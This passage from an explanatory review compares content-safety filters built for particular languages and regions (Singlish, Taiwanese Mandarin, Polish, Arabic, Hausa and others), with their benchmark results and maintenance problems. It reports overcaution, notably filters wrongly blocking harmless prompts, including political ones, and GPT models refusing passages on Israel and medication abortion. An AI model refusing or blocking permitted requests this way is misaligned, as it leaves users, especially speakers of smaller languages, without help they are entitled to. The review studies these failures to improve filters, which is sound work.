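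A wrongly blocked prompt can save the provider money, since the main model doesn't have to write an answer. The provider loses revenue if customers leave, but speakers of a small language may be too few for this to matter much. This weakens Hardt and colleagues' argument that whoever makes the decisions will improve a poor classifier because they bear the consequences. With content filters, much of the harm falls on users, who can't retrain the filter.

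Harmful requests that a filter misses can hurt people who have never used the service, such as the target of a threat that a model helped write. They may not know a model was involved, so they are unlikely to complain to the provider.

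## Building and maintaining filters for particular languages

Only developers can retrain a filter that works badly in a particular language, and they have tried several designs. Some train one classifier on a few languages and expect it to work in others. Others translate each message into English before filtering it, or build a filter for a single language or region.

### One classifier for many languages

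Bansal and Mishra built CREST, a classifier with about half a billion parameters, for 100 languages but trained it on examples in only 13. They started from XLM-R, a model pre-trained on ordinary text in 100 languages. XLM-R represents a sentence as a list of numbers called an embedding, and sentences from related languages tend to get similar embeddings.

To choose the 13 languages, Bansal and Mishra translated the MultiJail prompts into all 100 languages and averaged the embeddings for each language. They used a clustering algorithm to sort these averages into eight groups, then picked one or two well-resourced languages from each group, such as Hindi and Tamil. They translated the labelled English examples into the chosen languages and trained XLM-R to label text safe or unsafe. In principle, training on Hindi also helps the model label Marathi text, because the two languages have similar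 embeddings.

Training on a language from the same group helped more in Hindi's group than in the East and Southeast Asian group. A version trained only on Hindi averaged an F1 of 86.3% on six languages in Hindi's group, compared with 82.7% for a version trained only on Chinese. On six languages in the East and Southeast Asian group, the Chinese version led by less than a point. Training on both languages gave better results in both groups than training on either one alone.

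The full classifier's average F1 was between 82.6% and 86.3% in 11 low-resource languages it hadn't trained on, compared with 86.3% in English. These averages may hide a difference in how often it blocks harmless text. One of the six test sets, RedTeam2k, contains only harmful requests, so F1 there depends on recall alone. Its scores there mean CREST caught 78% of these requests in Hausa and 71% in English. On the Aegis test set, which mixes harmful and harmless texts, its F1 was lower in Hausa (78.3%) than in English (85.2%). A filter that blocks more text of both kinds in Hausa would produce this pattern, but Bansal and Mishra don't report false-block rates.

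Transfer fails when the classifier can't represent a language well. Icelandic had the lowest average of the 11 languages, and Bansal and Mishra think this is because its words take many forms, which XLM-R splits into fragments. Training on a language doesn't necessarily help if the examples are translations. A version trained on translated Sindhi examples scored 85.6% in Sindhi, slightly below the Hindi version's 86.1%.

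The classifier can also miss harms that its English examples don't cover. CREST's F1 was 56.8% on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a test set about cultural norms that wasn't translated from an English benchmark. A smaller version of CREST scored 69.4%, so using a larger model didn't make up for the missing examples.

### Translating before filtering

A developer who already has a good English filter can put a translator in front of it. *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) describes a system of this kind for 132 languages. One component identifies the language, then sends English text directly to the filter and other text to a translation model first. If a message mixes languages, the system translates the parts one by one. The filter, a guard model with 3 billion parameters, then writes out its reasoning and labels the English text.

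Upadhayay and Behzadan trained the guard model on about 100,000 texts. They labelled a text unsafe if at least two of a panel of language models and safety filters classified it as unsafe. For the translator, they used Google's translation service to put about 39,000 responses into the other languages, producing 5 million sentence pairs.

The system was tested on 500 texts from the same labelling process, in English and in translation. It labelled 97.2% correctly in English and 70.4% across the other languages. Labelling every text unsafe would have been correct about 55% of the time.

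| | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts missed | 4% | 35% |
| Harmless texts blocked | 1% | 23% |

The guard model always receives English text, so the translator is probably the source of most of the difference. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low scores in several languages to specific translation failures, which weren't limited to low-resource languages. The system was right about 85% of the time in Hindi but only about 70% in French and Spanish. Llama Guard 3, given the original text, scored 87% in French and 81% in Spanish. A developer therefore can't assume that a translator will work well enough for filtering just because the language has plenty of data.

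The test was also easier than real use, because its texts were translated from English by Google's translation service, and the system's own translator was trained on translations from that same service. Upadhayay and Behzadan acknowledge that the system struggles with slang and culture-specific harm, and call it a proof of concept.

A fluent translation can still change the meaning in ways that matter for safety. When a team in Qatar had people check over 200 machine-translated question-and-answer pairs, the translations averaged 4.49 out of 5, but one had turned "euthanasia" into "medical abortion".

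The design does have an advantage for messages in mixed languages. On 100 prompts that each combined questions in several languages, X-Guard was right 83% of the time, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3. Developers can also replace the translator for one language without changing the filter, which Upadhayay and Behzadan recommend as the next step.

### A filter for Singapore

Developers can train a separate filter on what people in one place actually write. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes one built by Singapore's government technology agency and a local university. Singaporeans often write Singlish, an everyday English that mixes in Chinese, Malay and Tamil words.

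The training set has 26,207 texts, of which 20,333 are comments from local online forums. Another 2,098 are comments that a language model rewrote as chatbot requests, and the rest come from public English datasets. Three language models labelled every text. The team chose these models from six candidates because their labels agreed best with those of six people. It discarded texts on which the three models disagreed.

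LionGuard 2 sends each text to OpenAI's embedding service and passes the resulting embedding to a small classifier with 0.85 million parameters. The table gives F1 scores on RabakBench, a Singaporean test set.

| Filter | Singlish | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1% | 66.6% |
| AWS Bedrock | 69.6% | not supported |
| Azure | 66.0% | 48.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0% | 7.4% |
| Google Model Armor | 62.5% | 73.4% |
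| Llama Guard 4 | 60.6% | 73.0% |

LionGuard 2 also led in Chinese and Malay, with scores of 87.8% and 78.4%, though the paper's tables are inconsistent about which score belongs to which language. In Tamil, at least one general filter beat it on each of the three local test sets.

The same four researchers built RabakBench, and both the filter and the test set use their definitions of harm. This probably accounts for some of the lead. On OpenAI's English moderation test set, which they did not build, LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 70.5%, compared with 82.2% for Llama Guard 3.

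The local comments made the biggest difference in the team's experiments. A version trained on them alone averaged 80.3%, compared with 45.3% for one trained only on public English data. When the team added machine-translated Malay and Tamil comments to a version trained on Singlish, its F1 on Tamil fell from 50.9% to 23.1%. The researchers suspect that the translating model softened or mistranslated toxic comments, which would leave harmless-sounding texts labelled as harmful.

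LionGuard 2 is in use on AI Guardian, a platform that lets Singapore's government developers add safety checks to their applications. Tan and colleagues don't report how often it makes mistakes there.

### A filter for Taiwan

Providers usually list Chinese as one language, or at most separate its two scripts, but usage also differs by place. For example, one common Mandarin word means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan and often "wife" elsewhere. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026), from the research arm of the Taiwanese telephone company Chunghwa Telecom, adapts Llama Guard 3 to Taiwanese usage.

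The team drew 18,134 prompts from two public collections, one of conversations with a Taiwanese chatbot and the other of post titles from a popular discussion board. They scored the texts with Perspective API and OpenAI's Moderation API, used the scores to select roughly 2,900, and had at least two people label each of these. To get more harmful examples, they used an uncensored language model to turn harmless prompts into harmful ones, and people checked the results.

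On 665 held-out prompts, the adapted model had an F1 of 96.5%, up from 67.6% for Llama Guard 3. It caught 94% of harmful prompts and blocked 0.2% of harmless ones, while Llama Guard 3 caught 56% and blocked 2.6%. About 69% of the harmful prompts that Llama Guard 3 missed were mock-innocent questions, which were common on the discussion board. One asked how many years it would take gay people to die out now that they could marry.

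Qwen3Guard made the opposite mistake, flagging 21 harmless prompts in strict mode, 18 of them about politics. In one, the user asked a chatbot to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine. Chu and colleagues consider this ordinary public debate in Taiwan, though it is politically sensitive in some other Mandarin-speaking places. More Chinese training data from those places could therefore cause more false blocks in Taiwan.

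The test prompts came from the same pool as the training data, so the filter had already been trained on the board's style of question. Most of the harmless prompts were texts that the automated tools had scored as low in toxicity. These were probably easy to recognise as harmless, which would help explain the tiny false-block rate. Any harmful slang that the tools missed would also have been labelled as harmless in the data.

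The adapted model's improvement on ToxicChat, an English test set from another team, is a better sign. Its F1 there was 64.5%, compared with 53.8% for the original. The approach also needs little data. A version trained on 1,078 prompts, about half of them harmful, reached 95.6% on the Taiwanese test, though it blocked 1.7% of harmless prompts.

### A filter for Polish

*Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) treats disagreement about what is harmful as useful information. More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 Polish texts from chatbot users and social media, with seven or eight ratings per text. The filter learned to predict the share of raters who put a text in each of five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. A text that two-thirds of raters called hateful therefore has a lower target score for hate than one that all of them called hateful.

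The team compared its smaller model (124 million parameters) with other filters on 3,000 randomly chosen Polish prompts. Annotators checked every prompt that any filter had flagged, using each filter's own definition of harm. The published percentages correspond to these counts.

| Filter | Prompts flagged | Correctly | Wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard | 85 | 66 | 19 |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 141 |
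| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 323 | 44 | 279 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 581 | 66 | 515 |

HerBERT-PL-Guard is another Polish filter of the same size, trained partly on translations of English data. Three of the filters flagged almost the same number of harmful prompts, but Bielik Guard wrongly flagged far fewer harmless ones. This evidence is unusually relevant because the prompts were ordinary ones from users of Polish chatbots. It is also one-sided, since the team that built Bielik Guard collected the prompts and organised the labelling. Nobody labelled the prompts that every filter passed, so the miss rates are unknown.

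Ordinary variation in typing still lowers recall. When the researchers altered another set of Polish texts by changing accents, capital letters and spacing, or by swapping characters, the smaller model's recall fell from 81% to 62%. Many people leave out Polish accents when they type quickly, so a test on tidy text would overstate how well the filter protects them.

### A filter for Arabic that also scores cultural norms

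*FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) describes an Arabic and English filter, built at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, that gives each answer one score for safety and another for how well it fits norms widely recognised in Arab societies. An answer that recommends frog meat as a delicacy might be safe but score poorly on cultural fit.

The training data contains 468,000 pairs of prompts and answers. The team made most of the safety examples by translating English ones with Google Translate. For the cultural examples, the team took topics from cases where users of a Qatari chatbot had flagged an answer as inconsistent with Arab norms, then had language models write prompts and answers on those topics. A panel of language models scored all the pairs from 1 to 5.

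FanarGuard's F1 on general safety tests was 84%. The best filter in the comparison, which is about four times as large, scored 86%. The team also built its own cultural test, with more than 1,000 prompts and human ratings of the answers. FanarGuard's scores differed from the human ratings by 0.79 points on average, about as much as the human raters differed from one another (0.80). A general language model given instructions about Arab norms differed from the human ratings by 0.91.

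These figures show that the filter predicts the raters' average view about as well as one rater predicts another's. They don't measure how many acceptable answers it would block at a given threshold. The filter's topics include gender roles, religion and minorities, and the researchers deliberately left out differences between Arab communities. A strict threshold on the cultural score could therefore block answers that many Arabic speakers want. The safety score is separate, so a company can apply it alone.

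### Keeping a filter up to date

All these filters learned from language as it was when their training data was collected. Taiwan's discussion-board collection dates from 2019, seven years before Chu and colleagues published their filter, so their test is weak evidence of how it handles newer slang from the board. Tan and colleagues split their forum comments by date, which better tests whether a filter can handle language newer than its training data. LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 77.0% on that test, compared with 88.1% on Singlish in RabakBench, though the two sets also differ in other ways.

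New slang requires new labels from people who understand it. Wróbel and colleagues keep a public page where anyone can rate more Polish texts, and users of the live demonstration can mark its decisions as right or wrong. Developers have to keep some of the new texts out of training as a fresh test set, or they will measure the filter on expressions it has already learned. Each test needs several hundred texts per language for each kind of error, so labeling is a recurring expense.

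Thresholds also need attention whenever the filter or its users change. The first version of Bielik Guard flagged too much text about crime, so Wróbel and colleagues recalibrated the crime category. The share of prompts wrongly flagged fell from 1.20% to 0.63%, but recall on a set of 520 harmful prompts, nearly all about crime, fell from 70% to 56%. The researchers attribute the change entirely to the threshold, but the AUC on that set also fell, from 0.974 to 0.959. Changing a threshold can't affect the AUC, so something else in the model must also have changed. Checking only for wrongly flagged prompts would have missed the drops in recall and AUC.

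A filter can change even when its developers don't touch it. LionGuard 2 depends on OpenAI's embeddings, and Tan and colleagues warn that they may have to retrain and retest the filter if OpenAI changes those embeddings. They also trained the same classifier on embeddings from other models. With an older Cohere model, F1 was 64.2% in Singlish and 56.4% in Tamil. With Cohere's newer model, it was 61.1% in Singlish but only 3.8% in Tamil. The 56.4% may be wrong, because the paper gives the older Cohere model the same Chinese, Malay and Tamil scores as another company's model, which suggests a copying error. Still, a developer who tested the newer model only in Singlish would not have known that it was nearly useless in Tamil.

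Appeals can reveal false blocks that a test set doesn't contain. They help only if the service tells users that a filter blocked their request and someone who reads the language reviews it. The reviewed text can then go into the next training or test set. The Qatari team used its users' complaints similarly to choose its cultural topics. But appeals, like other complaints, reveal few misses. They will also come mostly from languages with many users, so a developer who fixes the most common complaints first may leave languages with few users for last.

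### When hosted services change or close

Customers who rely on a provider's filter have less control over when it changes. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that checks hosted services on a regular schedule. The system sends 3,121 Wikipedia passages on 421 social and political topics to OpenAI's moderation service and asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat them. It tests DeepSeek with both the English passages and Chinese translations.

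Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across models, and some changed without announcement. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing many more passages about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 started refusing passages about medication abortion. The researchers point to political events at the time but don't claim to know the cause.

These refusals appeared in the models' output, and the study doesn't establish whether a filter or the model itself caused them. It also used only about seven passages per topic, so a few changed decisions can look like a large shift in one topic. The method is still a good one for customers to copy, because the passages stay the same and any change in the results must come from the service or from chance. Repeating each request would help to tell these apart. A company with users who write in Polish and Tamil could run a fixed set of passages in each language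 and look for changes that affect only one.

Providers also shut down services. Jigsaw has announced that Perspective API will end after 2026. Microsoft plans to retire Azure Content Moderator, one of the services Hartmann and colleagues tested, in early 2027, and directs customers to its newer Content Safety product.

Filter providers use different categories and scores, so when a customer switches, a threshold of 0.8 on the old service has no meaning on the new one. The new service may also cover fewer languages. Before the old service closes, customers need to run both filters on the same messages in each language, have people label the cases where the filters disagree, and set new thresholds. Saving the old scores would let them check later complaints against what the old filter would have done.

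The closure of a filtering service also affects developers who use it to build other filters. Chu and colleagues used Perspective API to choose which Taiwanese texts people should label. Anyone repeating their procedure after 2026 will need a different tool, which will select different texts and may miss different slang.

### Whether to fix the filter or the model

A filter added afterwards may be the wrong place to solve the problem. A 2026 review of 207 studies takes this view, arguing that developers must build safety in during pre-training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. One argument for this is that pre-training forms the model's patterns of behaviour. Fatehkia and colleagues note that pre-training text comes mostly from English and other well-resourced languages and carries Western assumptions, which later training has to suppress. A filter would have less to catch if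 the model learned about harm in every language from the start.

Fatehkia and colleagues argue instead that something outside the model has to check its answers if later training can't reliably remove what the model learned in pre-training.

Filters also take less time and hardware to train than large models. Tan and colleagues can retrain LionGuard 2's classifier in about a minute on an ordinary processor, and Wróbel and colleagues trained Bielik Guard in about two hours on a specialised chip. Repeating a large model's pre-training takes weeks or months on thousands of such chips, which is too long to wait when a new slur appears. Customers of a hosted model can't change its pre-training, but the Singaporean government could put its own filter around models from several companies.

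A filter built on a pre-trained model inherits that model's weaknesses. All the embedding models that Tan and colleagues tried, including one made for Indian languages, did poorly in Tamil. Their small classifier couldn't recover distinctions that the embeddings had lost, and translated examples made its performance worse.

The better remedy therefore depends on why the filter fails. Llama Guard 3 could evidently process Taiwanese Mandarin, because about a thousand local examples were enough to remove most of its errors on Chu and colleagues' test. Updating the filter is quick and cheap in such cases. If the underlying model barely represents the language, as seems to be true for Tamil, both the filter and the main model need better pre-training. Developers can tell which problem they have by training the filter on a small set of native examples and checking whether its AUC improves on texts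 from another source.
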